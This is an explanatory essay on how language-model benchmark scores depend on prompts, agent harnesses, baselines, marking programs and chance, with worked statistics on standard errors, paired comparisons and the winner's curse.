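Mai and Liang explain in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that Stanford built a standard MMLU leaderboard because the scores that nearly every developer already reported were hard to compare. Google had compared Gemini Ultra's heavily prompted score with GPT-4's five-shot score. Many developers did not publish their prompts or use open evaluation software, and some tested private versions of their models. Outsiders could get quite different results. For example, Google reported a five-shot score of 71.8% for the smaller Gemini Pro, while another research group measured 65.2%.

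Mai and Liang gave every model the same five solved examples in each of the 57 subjects and took the letter it wrote as its answer. Companies such as Anthropic did not provide the probabilities of the options, so Mai and Liang decided against comparing them, since a common setup can only use features that every model has.

Even then, they could not use one prompt for all models. Anthropic's interface accepted prompts for Claude 2 only if they were written as turns between a human and an assistant. Claude 3 replied in complete sentences, so they had to add the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." Without these exceptions, the leaderboard would have measured how well the Claude models handled an unfamiliar format.

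Mai and Liang list their HELM scores for 25 models beside the published ones. All eight models that companies offered only through their own services scored lower on HELM than in the published results, by 3.1 points on average and 5.0 at most. The 17 models with downloadable weights scored 0.5 points higher on average. The closed models' developers may have found better prompts than HELM's, or HELM's prompt may have suited the open models. Differences in model version also contribute to the gaps, since OpenAI had tested a private version of GPT-4.

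The common prompt changed some rankings. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had a published score of 78.5%, slightly ahead of the 77.6% for Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral. With HELM's common prompt, Mixtral scored 77.8% and Claude 2.1 scored 73.5%.

### What optimized prompts changed

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, kept HELM's questions and marking but varied the prompt. They connected HELM to DSPy, a framework for building prompts and improving them automatically, and tested six models on seven benchmarks with five methods:

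1. **HELM baseline.** The model gets a zero-shot instruction that does not ask for reasoning.
2. **Zero-shot predict.** The model gets the same instruction in DSPy's layout.
3. **Zero-shot chain of thought.** DSPy also asks the model to reason step by step.
4. **BFRS.** The model answers questions from the training set, and the program keeps its successful answers as possible examples. It then tries 16 random sets of up to three examples on at most 100 validation questions and keeps the best set.
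5. **MIPROv2.** The program also has a model write new instructions, and searches for the best combination of instruction and examples in 13 trials.

Using each model's best method raised the average score from 60.5% to 66.6%. The gain was 2.3 points for o3 Mini, an OpenAI model that reasons without being prompted to, and 12.6 points for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model. Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows three reversals. Each cell lists the baseline leader's score first.

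| Benchmark | Models | HELM baseline | Same chain-of-thought prompt | Best prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, harder exam questions | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1%, 76.3% | 76.2%, 79.7% | 78.4%, 80.6% |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 84.0%, 81.1% | 83.1%, 90.7% | 84.2%, 90.7% |
| MedCalc-Bench, medical calculations | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0%, 21.0% | 34.2%, 35.3% | 34.7%, 35.3% |

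All three reversals also appear in the column where both models get the same chain-of-thought prompt, so they come from letting every model reason and don't require a separate prompt for each one. The step-by-step instruction alone raised the average to 66.2%, compared with 66.3% for the two optimizers, which need labelled questions. The study therefore supports choosing a better common prompt at least as strongly as it supports tuning each model separately.

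Some of the reversals could be chance. Claude's 0.6-point lead on MedCalc-Bench is much smaller than the uncertainty of about three points around each score, but GPT-4o's lead on GSM8K is well outside the uncertainty. Aali and colleagues picked each model's best prompt by its score on the test questions, which slightly inflates the last column. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the six models rank in the same order in all three columns.

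Optimizing the prompt can also lower a score. On MMLU-Pro, where only 35 validation questions were available, MIPROv2 found a prompt that lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% to 56.5%. If a tester runs an optimizer once and reports the result as the model's best performance, that score could understate the model's best performance by more than the plain prompt's score would.

### Scoring models over many wordings

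Another option is to test every model on many wordings of each task's instructions and then decide how to combine the results. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions for 25 language and reasoning tasks and removed the faulty versions by hand, which left about 240 wordings per task for one benchmark and 175 for another. They tested up to 16 open models with 80 million to 15 billion weights on 100 questions per wording.

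The model T0pp ranked first on a task with one prompt wording and ninth with another that meant the same. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the prompt lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger Flan-T5 model's by 46%.

To measure how well the wordings agreed on the ranking, Mizrahi and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's W. Suppose m wordings each rank n models. Add up each model's ranks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average:

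W = 12 × S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

W is 1 if every wording gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. If one wording ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C, the models' ranks add up to 3, 3 and 6. The average total is 4, so S is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and W is 72 ÷ 96 = 0.75. W can therefore be fairly high even when the wordings disagree about which model is best, the only part of the ranking that matters for a state-of-the-art claim.

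W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of wordings ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. The most extreme pair will disagree partly by chance, because 175 wordings make more than 15,000 pairs and scores from 100 questions are noisy. The models are also small and old by current standards.

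Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that someone developing a general model look at performance across all the prompt wordings, because users will phrase their requests in many ways. Someone building one product can judge models by their best wording, since they will write the prompt themselves. On the word tasks, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 with the best wordings but did worse on average, so the two groups would rank the same models differently.

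### What an agent harness does

For agentic tasks, the choice between a common and an adapted setup is mostly a choice of harness. A language model remembers nothing between calls except what its next input contains. The harness prepares that input and carries out the model's requests:

1. The harness sends the model general instructions, the task, and a list of the actions or tools available, with the format for requesting them.
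2. The model reasons and requests an action, such as running a command, opening a file or pressing a button in a game.
3. The harness carries out the action and records the result, including any error message.
4. The harness puts together the next input from the history. If the history is too long, it drops old material, summarizes it (called compaction), or keeps only notes that the model chose to write.
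5. These steps repeat until the model finishes or reaches a limit on steps, tokens, time or money. The harness also decides whether to retry after a crash.

The harness now plays much the same role as the few-shot prompt did in 2020. Solved examples showed the model what form its answer should take, and tool descriptions show it how to act. A tester can change either without touching the weights. But the harness probably has more influence, because it rewrites the model's input at every step. If it discards something the model found early in a long task, the model may have to find it again. Marie cites SWE-agent, a coding harness that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without changing the model.

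Developers also train models for a particular harness. Willison quotes Meta's statement that it trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with Muse Code, its coding agent, so that the two would perform best as a pair. A neutral harness would put this model at a disadvantage that Muse Code customers never experience. Someone who wants to use the model in their own software would care more about the neutral result.

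### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve all of the games. The benchmark measures how efficiently a player uses actions compared with the median human who completed each level. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from earlier in 2026, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

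ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. In summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with it and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI objected that the harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 38.3% when the company reran it with two settings of its own interface, one that kept the reasoning between steps and one that summarized old material instead of cutting it off.

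In response, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejected harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepted general settings that are available to every user of the interface, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. A harness designed for a benchmark can be fitted too closely to it. The technology blog Noqta reports that in ARC Prize's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another when using a harness built for particular public games.

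When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with the standard harness and with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and summarizing long conversations. ARC Prize published the results for every reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
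|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Provider Adapter runs scored higher, yet even the most expensive of them cost less than the cheapest standard run. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. The effort setting changed the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness but by only about three with the adapter. This may be because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning has less to work out again at each step.

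OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's settings to Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness, an improvement of 92.1 points. The improvement is 54.9 points when both models use the standard harness and 61.6 when both use OpenAI's settings. Astra is far ahead of Sol in either fair comparison, but the difference in harnesses accounts for 37.2 points of the reported improvement by the first comparison and 30.5 by the second.

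By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, which names no harness beside the scores. With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's newsletters *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable's 97.72% therefore presumably comes from a setup adapted to Claude.

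GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2.3 points with adapted setups, and Fable 5.2 leads by 8.7 points with the common one. Both models solve almost everything with adapted setups, which leaves little room to separate them. The results with the common setup show that Fable is better at working with a minimal interface, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize considers this relevant because it expects a future artificial general intelligence to solve the games under these conditions. This advantage matters less to a customer whose software will use the developer's own memory features.

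ARC Prize's official testing policy now allows both harnesses and requires their results to be labelled and reported separately. It allows tools such as code execution only if the published configuration declares them. ARC Prize also ran Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run programs. Astra used it to build maze solvers and simulations of the games. ARC Prize treats this result as the performance of the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such help. The policy also limits each run to $10,000, but every run in the table above cost more than that.

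### Coding-agent scores from September 2026

The table combines launch results from September 2026, as a reader might, although the developers chose their own setups. The scores come from the launch page for GPT-6 Astra and from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. DeepSWE tests long coding tasks, and AutomationBench tests business workflows.

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1, Meta's page | DeepSWE v1.1, OpenAI's page | AutomationBench, Meta's page | AutomationBench, OpenAI's page |
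|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | – | 49.6% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 74.1% | – | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0% | 72.7% | 46.7% | 18.1% |

Opus 5 and Sol appear on both pages, and their DeepSWE scores differ by only 0.3 points between the pages, so the setups behind these rival scores are probably similar. Marie found that Meta took its rivals' scores from a public leaderboard but ran its own model itself. Muse Spark's 1.3-point lead over Astra therefore comes from comparing two developers' runs of their own models, and is too small to show which model codes better.

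The check fails badly on AutomationBench, where Meta's page lists nearly twice the score for Opus 5 that OpenAI's does. Astra looks much stronger than Muse Spark when each is compared with Opus 5. Astra scores 14.5 points above it on OpenAI's page, while Muse Spark scores 0.7 points below it on Meta's. Comparing the two new models' scores directly would instead put Muse Spark 8.2 points ahead. The comparison through Opus 5 is still rough, because a different setup can change the gaps between models as well as their scores.

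The same caution applies to comparisons with a developer's older models. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 20.4 points higher than version 1.2 on DeepSWE, but Meta labels the new model's scores with the effort setting "max" and the old model's with "xhigh". An unknown part of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

OpenAI's result on FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, shows that a default setup can be hard to distinguish from a tuned one. Astra was instructed to avoid unnecessary files and follow the conventions of the existing code. OpenAI says this instruction resembles part of the one Astra gets in Codex, its coding agent, and that it did not optimize the wording for the test. The score is a reasonable guide for Codex users, but a company using the model in its own software would have to write a similar instruction to expect the same result. On the broader version of the benchmark, Astra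 leads Claude Fable 5.1 by only 0.9 points, so even a small effect from the instruction could determine which model ranks higher.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5 and 10.3% for Sonnet 5. The Sonnet 5.5 score is also 12.7 points above the figure on OpenAI's page for Astra. The two Sonnet scores are more likely to share a setup because they come from one developer. A reader would need to know both harnesses to judge the lead over Astra.

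### Matching the setup to the purpose

The right comparison depends on what the reader wants to find out. The international NAAIMES guidance applies the same principle to whether evaluators should hold prompts constant. Buyers usually want default performance, so they should test each model in the product they would use, with its normal safeguards, limits and prices, on a sample of their own work. If they plan to spend time improving the prompt or harness, they should spend the same number of hours on each model and compare the results. The highest published score is a poor substitute for these tests because it may depend on a harness or an effort setting that they will not use.

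Measuring how much models have improved requires running the old and new models under a common protocol. Because a model can do badly for reasons specific to one protocol, it is better to run both models twice, once with a minimal setup and once with the features their developers provide. The ARC-AGI-3 results for Sol and Astra show a large improvement in both setups. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are not consistent across the two setups, so they support no general claim that one is the better agent.

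### Finding the highest performance for a safety threshold

Leading developers have safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a set level of ability in an area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. An evaluator checking a threshold needs to measure the best performance the model can produce, because attackers will write their own prompts, build their own harnesses and try repeatedly. A common setup that suits the model poorly could make a dangerous model look safe.

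Success is stronger evidence than failure in such a test, because a model that builds a working cyberattack with any realistic setup has the ability, while a failure shows only that the setup used did not bring it out. If a threshold had been set at 30% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored far below it with the standard harness and above it after OpenAI changed two settings.

OpenAI removed Astra's production safeguards before running it on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Experts working with the model also found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The released version refuses such tasks,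 so testing it would have missed the ability that the threshold concerns.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results on a test of covert influence campaigns from a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. This variant is less likely to refuse, and refusals can hide an ability. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 could help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones. It based the second judgement partly on weaknesses that persisted across its tests, so that judgement depends on how hard the testers tried to overcome them.

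Google sometimes relies on an older model's results to assess a new one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached none of the capability levels in Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Google found that the new model had no meaningful new abilities in the areas the framework covers, and concluded that it was unlikely to reach any of those levels either. This avoids repeating expensive tests, but if the earlier tests failed to bring out an ability, the new assessment can be wrong too.

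Outside evaluators face tighter limits. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before release. It used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research, and says it did not aim to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Users will have far longer to find better ways of using the model. A threshold evaluation should therefore report how many setups the testers tried, how long they spent, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If each new setup was still adding several points, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

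## Giving the baseline equal effort and allowing for chance

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities have a reason to keep looking for a setup that gets more out of a model, but researchers announcing an improvement have little reason to do the same for their baseline. A low baseline score makes the reported improvement look larger. Suppose a baseline model can score 64% with a suitable prompt but scores only 49% with the prompt its testers used. A training method that brings it to 71% then appears to add 22 points, although a better prompt alone would have added 15.

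### Seven papers on reinforcement learning

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers that propose ways to make language models reason better through reinforcement learning. Some gave the model very little guidance; one trained it on a single example, and three rewarded it for its own confidence. The reviewers compared the score each paper reported for its starting model with the score in the developer's official release or in standardized reruns from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which Prabhu also co-wrote.

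In most of the seven papers, the score reported for the model before training was well below the official or standardized one. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when it is properly evaluated. Chandak and colleagues conclude that better prompts and settings could have produced the same gains without any training. They did not rerun the models, and they guessed at the causes from the settings the papers disclosed. Their review therefore shows that the size of the published gains is unreliable, but not that the training methods had no effect.

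The causes they suggest all tend to hurt an untrained model more than a trained one:

- **Format.** A base model may state its answer in a sentence when the marking program expects it in a particular place. Training with rewards teaches the model where to put it.
- **Answer parsing.** The program may fail to recognize a correct answer written in an unexpected way.
- **Temperature.** Testers may ignore the developer's recommended setting. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature alone moved some models' average scores by up to 15 points.
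- **Output limit.** A model that hits the limit before it finishes gets no credit. Base models often keep writing because nothing has taught them to stop.
- **Missing examples.** Qwen's official scores come from few-shot prompts, and a zero-shot test withholds the help that solved examples give a base model.

The last cause is the most debatable, because the trained models often had no examples in their prompts either. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a zero-shot trained model with a few-shot starting model is not entirely fair. But they argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

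### Gains that come from the marking program

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a gain can come from format and parsing. Lyu collected publicly released pairs of models, each a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics. Both models in a pair answered the same questions, and Lyu marked their answers twice. The first marking used programs copied from public evaluation code, some of which read only answers placed in a box with a formatting command common in mathematical writing. The second used a single program that accepts a clearly stated answer in either the box or the text.

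One question asks for a runner's average speed. The base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put B in a box. Both are right, but a program that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points when the program read only boxes and 9.8 points when it read both forms in the same outputs.

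Lyu pooled 46 such comparisons from four pairs of 7-billion-weight models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. The average gain was 22.5 points with the copied programs and 4.0 with the single program, so about 82% of the reported gain came from where the models wrote their answers. The share was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses in place of Lyu's program. It was 79% when the prompt included an explicit instruction to box the answer, so a clear instruction did not solve the problem.

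These figures apply to small models on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, both the base and the trained models boxed nearly all the answers that Lyu's program could read. The format effect almost disappeared there for programs that read the last box. The effect was also close to zero for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained differently. Lyu chose which marking programs to apply to which benchmarks, so the 82% does not estimate the error in any published score.

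### A large gain from random rewards

One of the seven papers shows how much can depend on the starting score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with reinforcement learning. Besides the usual reward for correct answers, they tried rewards that carry little or no information about correctness. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same weights.

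| What earned a reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Nothing, rewards assigned at random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column gives only a rough idea of how much of the gain remains when the starting model is evaluated with a better setup. It mixes protocols, because the trained models' scores come from Shao and colleagues' setup and the 64.3% does not. The trained models might also have scored higher with a better setup.

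Shao and colleagues' own tests provide the best evidence about the baseline. They tested the untrained model with five prompts and recorded how many of its answers the marking program could read.

| Prompt for the untrained model | MATH-500 score | Readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
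| Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| A paragraph of Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The placeholder text has nothing to do with mathematics, yet it brought the untrained model within two points of the model trained on random rewards. Readability explains little of this gain, because switching from the default prompt to the placeholder text raised the share of readable answers by only 5.2 points but raised the score by 19.4.

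In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledges that papers using different prompts can report different baselines, but says its findings hold across several prompts. In the paper, the team repeated the training under other prompts with correct, format-based and random rewards. This reasonably supports the claim that such training can raise this model's score, but the figure of 21.4 points still depends on the default prompt. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues keep the figure but warn that gains from random rewards can be large without reflecting "genuine capability improvements".

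Random rewards can change a model because the training algorithm limits how far one update may raise a token's probability, in proportion to its current probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit, called clipping, strengthens the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Before training, about 65% of its responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training on uninformative rewards, the share with code was about 90% or higher. This shift can explain only part of the gain in score, because with both accuracies unchanged it would raise the score from 49.4% to about 58%. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." to the prompt raised the untrained model's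 score by 15.0 points, more than the reward for boxed answers did.

The cause of the gains remains disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping alone gives no useful learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama models, where Shao and colleagues mostly found none. Any explanation also has to account for the correct size of the gains, which depends on how well researchers ran the starting model.

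### What remains after a matched rerun

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models before and after training under the same setup, with the best temperature for each model, a suitable chat template and enough room to answer. On MATH-500, three reinforcement learning methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. Those gains of 12 to 15 points are far too large to be due to chance, so the seven-paper review does not show that such training has no effect.

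However, Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the model scored 82.9%, higher than all three. A paper that compares its method only with the base model leaves out an alternative that users can already download. But one trained model in the study, Open Reasoner Zero, beat the corresponding instruction-tuned model on five of six benchmarks.

Gains were smaller for models that had already learned to reason. OpenRS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics benchmarks for their 1.5-billion-weight models. In the rerun, the three OpenRS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, the 2024 edition of a hard American school mathematics exam, compared with 28.7% for their starting model. None of these differences was statistically significant. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, scored 37.0% and was the only one of these retrained 1.5-billion-weight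 models that improved significantly across the benchmarks.

A rerun can raise the new model's score as well as lower it. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested a small Nemotron reasoning model on six mathematics benchmarks, averaging 32 answers per question. The published score was 8.7 points above the rerun on one benchmark and 6.4 points below it on another, and four of the six published scores were below the rerun. Tu and colleagues also describe a recurring form of unequal effort, in which papers count a trained model as correct if any of several attempts succeeds but allow the base model only one attempt or a few.

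### Tuning simple baselines on a fixed budget

A baseline can be a simpler method rather than the same model before training. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) examined studies that use language models to classify linked documents, such as scientific papers that cite one another. These studies routinely claim state-of-the-art results over older techniques that need far less computation.

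Podstawski tuned four low-compute baselines on 24 tasks from three studies whose data splits were recoverable. He gave each baseline 50 trials and chose its settings by accuracy on validation questions, never on test questions. The baseline with the smallest median gap to the best language-model result predicts a document's class from its words, then corrects the prediction using the labels of linked documents. Its median gap was 2.3 points, and it came within three points or did better on 15 of the 24 tasks.

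Some of the published gains remained. The language-model result was significantly higher on 12 of the 22 tasks that allowed a significance test, and it led by more than ten points on documents from Reddit. The comparison also favored the language-model methods, because it set one fixed baseline against whichever of several methods had the best test score. Podstawski did not rerun the language-model methods, so the study tests the baselines fairly but does not establish that both sides received equal effort.

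Podstawski also read the released code of several papers in the field and found other ways in which a baseline can end up with a poor score:

- One program paired each document's text with a label from a file in a different order. The resulting baseline scored 29.1% in Podstawski's reconstruction, and 80.9% once the order was corrected. The researchers who released the program had published a text-only score of about 29% and concluded that the links between documents were enough for the task, but it is not certain that the score came from this code.
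- One paper's table contains 32 baseline scores identical to those in an earlier paper. Podstawski found no statement that the researchers had copied them.
- Two papers list scores of 94.23% and 81.76% for the same method on the same data split. The configurations may differ, so neither score is necessarily wrong, but copying one rather than the other changes a new method's lead by 12.5 points.

### Seeds, decoding settings and hardware

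Even a well-run baseline does not get the same score every time. When a model samples its words, a random seed determines its choices, so a different seed can produce a different answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 questions, and by up to 13 on AMC'23, which has 40.

Other choices that papers often don't report had effects of similar size. Changing top_p, which restricts sampling to the most likely words, changed average scores by up to 8 points. The same model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters with different hardware, even after averaging over seeds. Small rounding differences between machines can change one word early in a solution, which may change everything after it. Two evaluation programs gave identical scores to one model but scored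 another at 22.2% and 17.7%.

The papers behind these models used very different settings. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of averaged runs from one to 64. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small benchmarks, because the average was much more stable with that many.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a model would answer a share p of all questions of some kind correctly, and a benchmark is a random sample of n such questions. Each question contributes 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the variance of such a quantity is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent questions divides the variance by n. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and p, is the square root of the result:

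standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If two models are equally good, the measured difference will exceed about two of these standard errors only one time in twenty.

| Benchmark | Questions | Value of one question, in points | Standard error near 80%, in points | Lead needed to exceed chance, in points |
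|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 20.2 |
| AMC'23 | 40 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 17.5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 0.007 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The last column uses the one-in-twenty standard, with the two scores treated as independent. On a single year of AIME, a model would have to solve about six more questions than an equally good rival to meet that standard.

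On MedQA, GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2% and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. The standard errors of these scores are 0.83 and 0.96 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.83² + 0.96²), or 1.27 points. The 3.7-point lead is about 2.9 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. The larger version of Medprompt, with more examples and more votes, scored 90.6%. Its 0.4-point lead over the standard version is about five questions, or a third of a standard error, so it is no evidence that the extra examples and votes helped.

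A standard error accounts only for chance in which questions the benchmark contains. It does not correct for a poor prompt, a faulty grading program or a difference in the number of attempts. A 15-point gap between two prompts on MATH-500 is many standard errors wide, but it does not show which of two models is better.

Running more seeds averages out the variation between runs, but not the chance involved in which questions a benchmark includes. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' reruns, the starting model of OpenRS averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. The average of ten runs therefore estimates the model's accuracy on those 30 questions with a standard error of about 1.5 points. For its accuracy on other questions of the same kind, the standard error falls only from about 8.3 points with one run to 6.9 with ten, and reducing it much further requires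 more questions.

### Comparing two models question by question

The formula for independent scores wastes information when both models answer the same questions. Hard questions tend to defeat both, and easy ones are right for both, so neither kind helps to tell them apart. A paired comparison looks at the questions on which exactly one model is right. Let b be the number that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right:

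difference = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The totals for Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2 imply that b − c is about 47 but do not determine b and c. The table gives two possibilities for their values.

| Overlap between the errors | Only GPT-4 right | Only Med-PaLM 2 right | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more than chance would produce | 155 | 108 | 1.27 points | 2.9 |
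| Substantial (invented for illustration) | 87 | 40 | 0.88 points | 4.2 |

The lead is 3.7 points in both rows, but it is stronger evidence in the second. Pairing the scores by question usually makes the comparison more sensitive because models tend to fail on the same questions. It can also show that a small lead is unlikely to be chance. On MedQA, a lead of 15 questions is about 1.2 points and looks like chance if one treats the scores as independent. If the models disagree on only 35 questions, split 25 to 10, the lead is more than 2.5 standard errors.

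With several seeds per model, a tester first averages each model's results on each question, then subtracts one model's average from the other's for that question. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. Treating ten runs of 30 questions as 300 separate questions would make the result look far more certain than it is.

### The winner's curse

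Reporting the highest score among several equally good prompts inflates the result, just as keeping the best of eight runs on a test set does. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the errors in the prompts' scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected inflation, measured in standard errors, depends only on the number of prompts.

| Equally good prompts tried | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors |
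|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

On MedQA, with scores near 90%, the best of ten prompts would look about 1.3 points better than it is. On a 30-question exam with scores near 30%, it would look about 13 points better, or almost four questions. If a developer tries ten prompts on its own model and one on the baseline, only its own model gets this advantage.

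Independent errors are the worst case. In practice, the prompts run on the same model and the same questions, so they have some of their error in common. An easy set of questions raises all ten scores together and does not affect which prompt wins. If half of the variance is shared, the excess for ten prompts falls from 1.5 to 1.1 standard errors. If one prompt really is much better than the others, it will usually win because it is better, which reduces the excess further.

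*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in real prompt tuning. Two automatic methods searched for prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, and each search produced a shortlist of up to ten prompts. The researchers then scored every shortlisted prompt on more than 1,000 separate questions. The highest of these scores was, on average, between 1.0 and 3.1 points above the researchers' reference value. Using the highest score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 109 of 176 cases.

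Their correction, called SIREN, works as follows:

1. Freeze the shortlist, so that no new prompts can enter.
2. Split the evaluation questions at random into two halves.
3. Use the first half to decide how much weight each prompt gets.
4. Score the weighted combination on the second half, which played no part in the decision.
5. Repeat with ten different splits and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions, which takes account of both the choice of prompt and the final scoring.

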